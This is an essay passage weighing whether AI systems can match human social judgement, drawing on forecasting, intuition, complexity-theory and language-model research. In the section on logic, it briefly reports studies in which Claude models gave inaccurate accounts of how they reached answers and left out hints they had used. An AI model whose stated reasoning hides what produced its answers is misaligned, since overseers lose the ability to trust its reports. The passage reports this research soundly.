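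Later studies disagree about how far this result generalises. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found instead that the model beat simple rules at identifying active customers, predicting how often each would buy and picking the top ones. *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2017) suggests that where the standard model does lose, it may be because it leaves out factors such as advertising campaigns and regular buying patterns, in which case the remedy would be a fuller model.

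*Prediction with Smart Data*, however, reports that the hiatus rule beat complex algorithms, including machine learning, in many of 60 data sets from business, weather, sport and medicine. In most of these settings, the time since something last happened was by far the most useful clue, and giving the algorithms more variables didn't help. Small samples weren't the main reason for the rule's success.

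When a single clue carries nearly all the useful information, a rule that uses only that clue has little bias. For example, how long a customer has been silent may be nearly all a company needs to know to judge whether he has left. With more cases, a flexible model could catch up with such a rule, but it would have little room to do better. Most social problems are probably not like this. A colleague's silence can mean anger, concentration or pain, so people need other clues to interpret it.

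### The record of formulas against experts

None of this shows that human judgement beats calculation. The hiatus rule is itself a calculation that a programmer could write in one line. To find out whether people predict better than formulas, researchers have to give both the same cases.

In 1954, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies comparing intuition with calculation. Most tested whether clinical psychologists or simple statistical formulas better predicted outcomes such as success at college, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

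*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, although one might expect human intuition to help most when people talk face to face.

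The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), break the 136 studies down as follows:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula better | 63 | 46% |
| No real difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician better | 8 | 6% |

Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, so the experts often did as well as the formulas. But a formula that ties with an expert is usually cheaper, and people who believe in clinical intuition would have expected the experts to win many more than eight.

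A large part of the trouble with intuition is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from the personality test results of 861 patients whether each was psychotic or neurotic. He worked out a formula to approximate each clinician's judgements, then compared the formula with the clinician on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they always produced the same answer from the same information, and a tired or distracted person doesn't always do that.

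Meehl's and Gigerenzer's findings are therefore more compatible than their reputations suggest. Robyn Dawes and others showed in the 1970s that adding up clues with equal weights often predicts about as well as finding the best weight for each. A simple formula applied consistently can beat both an inconsistent expert and a complex model fitted too closely to a few cases. The manager might do better still by listing three signs that someone is about to resign and counting how many each person shows, rather than going by his feeling about them.

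### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case where a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on factors such as his age and habits. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would lower the estimate, but the formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data.

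A manager may learn over lunch that a colleague's husband has taken a job in Lisbon, and this one fact could be more useful than years of personnel records. People who know somebody well come across such facts all the time, often without looking for them.

However, Meehl's example works because the fact is easy to verify and its effect is almost certain. Most reasons people give for making an exception aren't like that. To a worried manager, "She seemed a bit cold this morning" can seem as decisive as a broken leg, but it may mean nothing. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so lose more accuracy than they gain. The clinicians in Meehl's 1954 review had information that the formulas lacked, but they rarely made more accurate predictions.

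Unlike Meehl's formulas, a language model isn't limited to a fixed list of variables. If the manager types that the husband has taken a job in Lisbon, the model can use that fact even if no data set ever had a column for it. But it may not have access to what the manager learns over lunch. The broken-leg problem is therefore serious for older statistical formulas, but for newer systems it depends mainly on whether someone tells them the relevant facts. Newer systems could also find too many exceptions, just as clinicians do.

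### When experts can trust their intuition

Kahneman and Klein started from opposing views of intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain of them. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who often thought of a single course of action, imagined how it would turn out, and were right.

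They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough to provide valid clues to what will happen.
- The person has had long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and fire commanders soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers have no such clues, because any public clue would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein considered long-range political forecasting equally hopeless, although forecasters in later tournaments showed real skill over shorter periods.

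People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from experience or from a lucky guess, so feeling sure isn't one of the conditions under which intuition beats calculation.

Some social judgements easily meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein give the example of hearing tension or tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone, which anyone can do. The voice contains good clues, and the other person often confirms the guess within a minute. After years of practice, a wife can probably tell her husband's mood from his "hello" better than any stranger could.

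Good intuition is much harder to develop in hiring, because the results of a decision may take a year to appear and an employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. A review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, put personnel selectors among the professionals who perform poorly despite experience, along with court judges and clinical psychologists. People also seldom learn which lies have fooled them, which may help explain why they detect lies only slightly better than chance.

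Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease himself. Hogarth calls an environment like this "wicked", and offices can be wicked too. A manager who suspects that a colleague is disloyal may stop inviting her to meetings. When she leaves six months later, he thinks he was right about her, though being excluded may have driven her out.

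The same person can therefore be good at one social judgement and bad at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule among professionals. The manager may be excellent at hearing that his colleague is angry but bad at predicting whether she will resign. His success at recognising her anger could make him too confident in that prediction.

Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in two kinds of environment. In the first, the clues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently. The second is so predictable that people err only when their attention lapses, as with the automatic trains at airports. People therefore have their best chance in between, where the clues are good but nobody has recorded enough similar cases to build an algorithm.

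### What a learning system can do about it

Neither of the two conditions requires a human being. Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a situation calls up something stored in memory. A machine that learns patterns from examples does something similar. There is no obvious reason it couldn't develop skilled intuitions if it has valid clues and good feedback.

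Machines can use simple rules too. Gigerenzer's *Psychological AI* proposes building human heuristics into algorithms, and uses the flu rule as an example. Machine learning has long had methods that accept some bias in return for lower variance. Ridge regression shrinks the weights it gives to clues, so that a few odd cases have less effect on its predictions. The naive Bayes classifier, used in early spam filters, treats clues as unrelated even when they obviously aren't, yet it often beats more sophisticated methods.

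A system can also test a simple rule and a flexible model on cases it has set aside, and keep whichever predicts better. In the invented example, a system that always chose correctly would have an error of 5 with ten cases and 2 with sixty, so it would never do worse than the rule. A real system would sometimes choose wrongly, most often when it had few cases to spare for the test. Extra thinking can help, but it can also make performance worse. Expert golfers putt better when they have only three seconds, and language models are sometimes less accurate when they reason more.

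The other reply to Gigerenzer is that a machine can draw on far more cases. A manager might see a hundred resignations in his career. A large employer has records of many thousands, and a language model has learned from an enormous number of written accounts of people who were passed over, lied to or left. There may still be few cases for this particular woman, but a system can start from what people in her position usually do and adjust as it learns more about her. A good manager does much the same with a new employee, using fewer examples.

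More cases reduce variance, but they don't remove bias. People write about the colleague who stormed out more often than the one who sulked and got over it, so a system that learned mainly from stories might overpredict dramatic reactions. Suppose this raised the flexible model's squared bias from 1 to 6. Its error would then stay above the simple rule's error of 5 even with a million stories. To reduce that bias, it would need records of what ordinary people actually did.

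## Is social life too complex for a machine to model?

Records of ordinary people's behaviour can help a machine only if that behaviour has patterns a model can capture. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no model could capture them well enough. They think AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and they devote separate chapters to why machines won't master language and why they won't master social interaction.

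Their argument, slightly simplified, goes like this:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
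6. So AGI is impossible.

In a complex system, in the technical sense, the parts and their roles change over time, the boundary with the surroundings shifts, a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and small differences can grow into large ones. A pendulum clock is complicated but not complex, because its parts stay the same and a few equations describe how it moves. An office fits the definition of a complex system quite well, because people join and leave, and a phrase like "it's fine" can be good news one day and a threat the next.

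Landgrebe and Smith think conversation is like this too. Each conversation creates its own context and changes what the speakers want, so in their view nobody can collect a representative sample of conversations to train a machine on. To show how much behaviour depends on its setting, they cite *One Boy's Day* (1951), in which psychologists took about 450 pages to record everything a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town did on one day.

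In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rely most on one property of complex systems, non-ergodicity. In a non-ergodic process, what happens to one individual over time can differ from the average over many individuals. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a game in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90. Over a long run, a typical player's money shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Nearly everyone eventually loses almost all their money, while the winnings of a few very lucky players keep the average rising.

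Similarly, a survey of a thousand office teams could find that blunt criticism helped on average. The same criticism might still ruin almost any team whose manager used it every week.

Machine learning normally assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training cases, meaning that the same things will happen about as often. Landgrebe and Smith say that the distribution of human behaviour keeps changing, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future. This is a stronger claim than Gigerenzer's stable-world principle.

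Peters's game doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It is non-ergodic, yet anyone with a calculator can work out what will happen to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack even this much regularity, but then they need to show that social life lacks it, and much of social life is quite repetitive. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean a machine will fail. The manager has no guarantee that his colleague will react as she did last year, and he still guesses right fairly often.

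### Impossible, or just very hard?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, thinks the book shows at most a practical difficulty. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the stronger claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, but he finds that their evidence supports only the weaker one.

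Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" in the same sense that the halting problem is impossible to solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. He showed that the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of this kind. They argue instead that modelling the mind would take a bigger breakthrough than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also points out that the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that nobody can understand them.

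Some defenders of AGI appeal to physics instead. The brain is a physical system, and according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle a suitable computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to copy a brain particle by particle. Even simple nervous systems are hard to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader, mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons whose behaviour researchers still couldn't model after mapping every connection. But Landgrebe and Smith also say that they don't consider a complex system uncomputable once its dynamics are known. The obstacle is then getting the information, which seems much closer to Rapaport's practical difficulty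 than to the halting problem.

The weakest premise is probably that an AGI has to emulate the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a person, which means going through the same steps, from simulating one, which means getting the same results by any method. He cites the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's point that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) compares building AGI to modelling hurricanes in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Forecasters need a very accurate model of a particular hurricane to predict where it will come ashore, but they need much less to build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Simon argues that building AGI is the easier kind of task, because an AGI only needs human-level intelligence and needn't be a copy of anyone. He adds that artificial systems can be complex themselves. For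 instance, a neural network in training changes its own parameters and can get stuck in one region of the possible solutions, which makes it non-ergodic.

Language models are evidence that engineers can reproduce a human ability without modelling the brain that has it. In 2023, the Astral Codex Ten reviewer wrote that these models had mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning. Landgrebe and Smith answer that models may score well because test answers leaked into their training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. A test of social understanding has the same weakness if its stories and answers are online.

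Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing. But they also expect machines to fail on material outside their training data, and this already looks doubtful. GPT-6 Astra did well in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, although these had very little to do with people.

### People don't have a complete model either

The manager has no mathematical model of his colleague's brain. He knows that she usually argues and this time she hasn't, so he guesses that she is upset. He asks her about it over coffee and changes his plan when he hears her answer. It isn't obvious why a machine would need a complete model to do the same.

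Landgrebe and Smith think intelligence is the brain's ability to produce "responses adequate to the situation without any preparation", and that machines can't have it. But people have had a lot of preparation. A manager has decades of experience with other people, on top of whatever evolution gave him. When he moves to a country with different manners, he gets things wrong for a while.

Simon asks what "coping" means here. People don't cope very well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and when they do, it is largely thanks to imperfect computer models. If rough models are enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people can't cope either.

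Rapaport makes the same point about driving. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide, but human drivers don't have that. The cars would only need to have fewer serious accidents than people do. He also thinks that models are useful because they leave things out. For example, a hot-air balloon pilot is better off not knowing what each atom of gas is doing.

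In the earlier *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) wrote that a machine can emulate the human mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison may even support the view that a machine could handle social life better than people do, since partial forecasts are still far better than what most people can tell by looking at the sky.

Complexity rules out perfect prediction of social life, for people as much as for machines. To establish that it limits only machines, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people handle new situations in a way no program could imitate, but they mostly assert this.

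### How do you know which facts matter?

An incomplete model is useful only if it leaves out the right things. Suppose the manager hears "It's fine" and has to decide how long to pause before replying. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, uses the length of a pause as an example of something computers can't work out, taking the example from Landgrebe and Smith. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, how emotional the moment is, the other person's social standing, and whether she has just looked at her phone. It might also depend on whether she is speaking a second language or whether her father is in hospital. The colour of the carpet almost certainly doesn't matter. The list of possible facts is endless, so the manager couldn't check each one for relevance in time to reply.

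Philosophers call this the frame problem. It began as a narrower problem in symbolic AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They were trying to prove logically that one person could start a telephone conversation with another, and they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts, a programmer might need as many as *n* × *m* such statements about what stays the same, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 facts.

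Logicians have mostly solved this narrower problem. In 1991 Ray Reiter showed that in many cases a programmer can write one rule per fact, listing every action that changes it, and let the program assume that nothing else does. The example then needs about 1,000 rules instead of 100,000.

The problem of relevance is harder. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with an imaginary robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot is still proving that pulling out a wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. Its designers then build another robot that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it does nothing because it is busy listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

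Language models avoid the narrower problem, since they don't keep a list of facts with rules for updating them. They also have a learned substitute for judging relevance, called attention. As a model processes each word, it assigns weights to the earlier words that determine how much each one influences the result. Training adjusts how the model sets these weights. After training on many stories, a model will probably give more weight to "she had just looked at her phone" than to a mention of the carpet. Calculation per word is also limited, so the model doesn't stall as Dennett's robots do, although a reasoning model can produce far too many words on a simple question.

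But attention isn't a complete solution. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the language models of the time became much less accurate. A system that learned from typical cases could also easily miss a fact that is nearly always trivial but matters just once.

All of this is true of people too. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes between basketball players. About half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. People seem to judge what is relevant with fast shortcuts that sometimes fail, and if Dreyfus was right, their bodies supply some of these shortcuts. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the main human advantage is probably access to facts that nobody has given the machine.

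### Would learning human behaviour take too long?

Even if a machine could in principle learn what matters, it might take longer than anyone could wait. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that it would. They stress how general human thinking is. For example, a person can play chess, wonder why her opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel.

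They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in that situation, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If people might give 5 of 100 possible replies to "It's fine", a random program gives a human-like reply 5% of the time, and Dr Ingenia only has to do a little better than that. Her margin, ε(*n*), may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. She also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

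The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a tractable method, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
2. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which is true.
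3. Dr Ingenia could solve this by running her method on the examples several times and testing the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program clearly beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist.
4. But Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science.
5. So Dr Ingenia can't have a tractable method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in easy tests but behaves very differently from people in a huge number of situations.

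In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out a gap between the proof and this conclusion. The proof needs Dr Ingenia's method to work on almost any data that a computer could efficiently generate, including data that has nothing to do with people. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people who have just had bad news tend to say one of a fairly small number of things. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

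Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning, applied to photographs instead of human behaviour, would "prove" that computers can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Computers have done this well since 2012. The same reasoning would even "prove" that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

He doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is possible. Somebody might still repair the proof, but they would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and a reason to think it is hard to learn. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Early image networks succeeded partly because their design suited photographs. A design suited to learning about people may also exist, even if nobody would find it by blind search.

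Children also pose a problem for the pessimistic conclusion, because they learn the language and manners of wherever they grow up from a limited number of examples. If human behaviour had as little usable structure as the hardest data in the proof, children couldn't learn it either. Evolution may have given children the right inductive biases, but the theorem doesn't settle whether engineers can find biases that work as well.

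Behaving like people is also different from behaving well. In Dr Ingenia's task, a reply counts as correct only if a person might have given it, so a reply more tactful than anything a person would think of would count as a mistake.

### Chaos and how far ahead anyone can see

A machine that had learned how people generally behave might still be unable to predict what they will do next month. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith write that the results of an approximate model "will deviate exponentially from reality". This happens in chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961, when he restarted a computer weather simulation from a printout that gave 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

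A simple formula shows how far ahead anyone can forecast such a system. Suppose the error in a forecast grows as

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ · *e*^(λ*t*)

where *d*₀ is the error in the first measurement, *t* is the time since then, and λ is the rate of growth. Let *D* be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when *D* = *d*₀ · *e*^(λ*T*). Dividing by *d*₀ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

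*T* = (1/λ) · ln(*D*/*d*₀)

Suppose errors double every day. Then *e*^λ = 2, so λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per day. If the first measurement is a thousand times more accurate than the forecast needs to be, the horizon is ln(1,000)/0.693 ≈ 10 days. Making that measurement another thousand times more accurate adds only ten more days.

| First error compared with the largest useful error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
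| One thousandth | 10 days |
| One millionth | 20 days |
| One billionth | 30 days |

The growth rate of errors matters much more than the precision of the measurements. If errors doubled every ten days instead of every day, the horizon in the first row would be 100 days with the same measurements.

Real weather behaves roughly like this. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the initial errors to a tenth would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. That is consistent with errors doubling about every day and a half. They put the ultimate limit of such forecasts at around two weeks.

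The formula fits societies less well. Nobody has measured λ for an office, and it isn't clear what anyone would measure, since there is no agreed scale for how wrong a manager is about his team's mood. Some social events look chaotic. An email sent to the wrong person can end a career, and a chance meeting at a bus stop can lead to a marriage. But in many parts of social life, errors shrink instead of growing. If a train is late or someone forgets an appointment, timetables, contracts, habits and apologies usually bring things back to normal. Even someone who knows very little about a team can pretty safely forecast that most of them will be at work next Tuesday.

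Averages can also be predictable when individual cases aren't. Climate scientists can say that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day, and a large employer can estimate how many people will resign next year without knowing who. Some social uncertainty has causes other than chaos. A new law or an illness can come from outside what the forecaster was tracking, and people, unlike the weather, react to forecasts about themselves. If an employee hears that her manager expects her to resign, she may start looking for a job, or she may stay to prove him wrong.

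Where chaos limits prediction, a person and a machine with the same starting information and equally good models can forecast equally far ahead. A machine with far better information would forecast further ahead, but in the example above it would need to measure a thousand times more accurately than the manager to gain ten days on him. It could gain much more if his forecasts are bad for other reasons, such as poor memory or wishful thinking. Only forecasting experiments can show how much of the unpredictability of lives and events comes from such avoidable errors.

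A short forecasting horizon is also less of a problem for someone who can keep checking. The manager doesn't need to know on Monday what his colleague will feel in three weeks if he can talk to her every few days and correct his mistakes while they are small. A machine could also manage with short forecasts if she were willing to keep talking to it.

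## Are AI systems machines of pure logic?

People who favour human judgement often picture AI as deducing the conclusions that people reach by intuition. On this view, if social life mostly calls for intuition, AI is unsuited to it, however powerful it becomes.

The description "machines of pure logic" fits symbolic AI well. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in which people write common-sense knowledge in a logical language so that a program can draw conclusions from it. After four decades, Cyc can explain its deductions, but it would be a poor source of advice on how to handle a tense meeting.

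The description "machines of pure logic" fits language models badly. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that the most powerful AI systems of the time came from imitating human language on a huge scale, not from rational calculation. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones for their owners. In 2016, AI safety researchers thought this would be hard because a designer would have to spell out what people want, with all its common-sense exceptions. A language model has already learned from text that a phone probably belongs to somebody and a wrapper probably doesn't, so a user can just tell it to behave like a human janitor.

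A computer does exact arithmetic to run a language model, but this doesn't make the model purely logical, just as simulating a storm with exact arithmetic doesn't make the storm logical. The arithmetic calculates how likely each possible next word is, using billions of numbers adjusted during training. No programmer wrote in a rule such as "don't press an angry colleague in public".

Even when adding two numbers, a model may not use the textbook method. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. It was wrong about its own method, as Dreyfus's instructor pilots were about how they scanned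 their instruments.

Language models also make mistakes that a logician wouldn't. The argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but many people accept it because they know the conclusion is true. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, too, are more likely to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable.

Developers added explicit reasoning later. To make a reasoning model, they typically start with a language model and have it attempt many problems, often in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Training then strengthens the methods that led to correct answers. Leibo and colleagues wrote just as this approach was starting to spread, so their account of where AI's abilities come from is now incomplete. But a reasoning model still writes its steps one word at a time, and the steps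 don't always reveal what produced the answer. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written steps mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

Leibo and colleagues also model people as pattern completers. On their account, someone who walks into a funeral whispers because their brain fills in what a person like them does in a place like that, much as a language model fills in the next word, and not because they have calculated the costs and benefits. Leibo and colleagues offer this as a useful model and don't insist that brains really work this way. If it is even roughly right, people and language models have more in common with each other than either has with Cyc.

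None of this means that a language model feels anything. It has intuition only in Herbert Simon's limited sense, in which a situation prompts the recall of something learned earlier. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough for social judgement.

### Laughing at a job interview

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what models can learn about social norms from text. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus and flirting in church. The study also had 555 participants, all Americans, who each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

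The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of every scenario, and averaged its answers. They measured how far the model's estimates and each participant's own ratings fell from the group's averages. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 participants.

Three later models did nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 99.5% of the participants, GPT-5 beat 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 98.0%. Part of this advantage came from the models being able to give decimal answers such as 6.4, while people had to choose whole numbers. When Strimling and colleagues rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, the three still beat 98.7%, 97.8% and 96.0% of the participants, and GPT-4.5 beat all but two.

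A more serious objection is that the people and the models were doing different tasks. The participants gave their own ratings, whereas the models predicted the average. Suppose a woman sees nothing wrong with reading a book on a date and rates it 7, although she knows that most people would give it a 2. The study counts this as an error of 5 points, even though she understands the norm and just disagrees with it.

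Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. This is plausible for belching in church but less so for chewing gum in a park. They suggest that a future study also ask people to predict the average rating. People would probably come closer to the average that way than they did in this study, and some might beat the models.

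The comparison also sets one person against something like a crowd. When many people estimate the same thing, their quirks tend to cancel out, so the average is usually more accurate than most of their estimates. A language model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, and its estimate may benefit in the same way. The study therefore hasn't shown that models do better than a group of people who can confer, though a model's answers are no less useful to a newcomer who wants to know whether to take a selfie at a family dinner.

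The table shows each model's errors, calculated as its estimate minus the human average. A negative number means the model rated the behaviour less acceptable than people did.

| Scenario | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend while in one's room | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
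| Kissing at the movies | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

GPT-4.5's oddest mistake, about waving to a friend in one's own room, disappeared in the later models, but all four models shared some others. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models overrate kissing at the movies because films and novels often show it but seldom show the people sitting behind the couple. The models may underrate mumbling there because it sounds rude in general, although in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. These explanations are guesses, but if the first is right, it is an example of the bias that comes from learning about life through stories.

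Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.60. Checking one model's advice against another's therefore gives less protection than people might expect, because the second model will often be wrong in the same direction.

The study covers only American norms, and models may do worse on cultures that appear less often in their training data. The scenarios also extend a set that two psychologists published in 1974, so the training data may include older ratings of some of them. Even so, the models learned these norms without physically being in settings such as church. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system needs a body to acquire social judgement, at least about norms that people write about.

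### Written tests of emotional intelligence

Calming a colleague down takes more than knowing that it is wrong to shout at her. Psychologists have written tests of whether people know how to handle such situations, and in 2025 Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five of them to six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. In one question, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. Michael's options include arguing with the colleague, resenting him in silence, stealing an idea back and talking to his boss. The test counts talking to the boss as correct.

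The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who had taken the tests when psychologists first validated them. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. The two versions were about equally difficult. A system that had only memorised the published answers would have struggled to write new questions of the right difficulty, so leaked answers probably don't explain the whole result.

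It's less clear how much a high score shows about a model's social ability. The correct answers come from theories of emotion or from experts, and a model trained on many advice columns and psychology textbooks is well placed to agree with experts. A real office may also have complications that the test leaves out, such as Michael's boss being the thief's best friend. Damasio's brain-injured patients knew how to behave and often didn't. A language model doesn't have their injury, but it might still choose the best option from a list and fail to do the right thing unprompted.

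### What does she think he knows?

Psychologists often test mental-state reasoning with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look when she comes back, a child has to understand that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket. Most children can do this by about age five.

Early results with language models depended heavily on wording. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 solved standard stories but failed when he changed a detail. In one, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, it made the same prediction, although she could see the popcorn.

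James Strachan and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024, with 1,907 people and several kinds of test. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and irony. It did worse at spotting a faux pas, as when a guest insults her host's new curtains. The model identified the remark as hurtful but gave no definite answer on whether the guest knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly. Its difficulty seems to have been excessive caution, which would also be a weakness in a friend.

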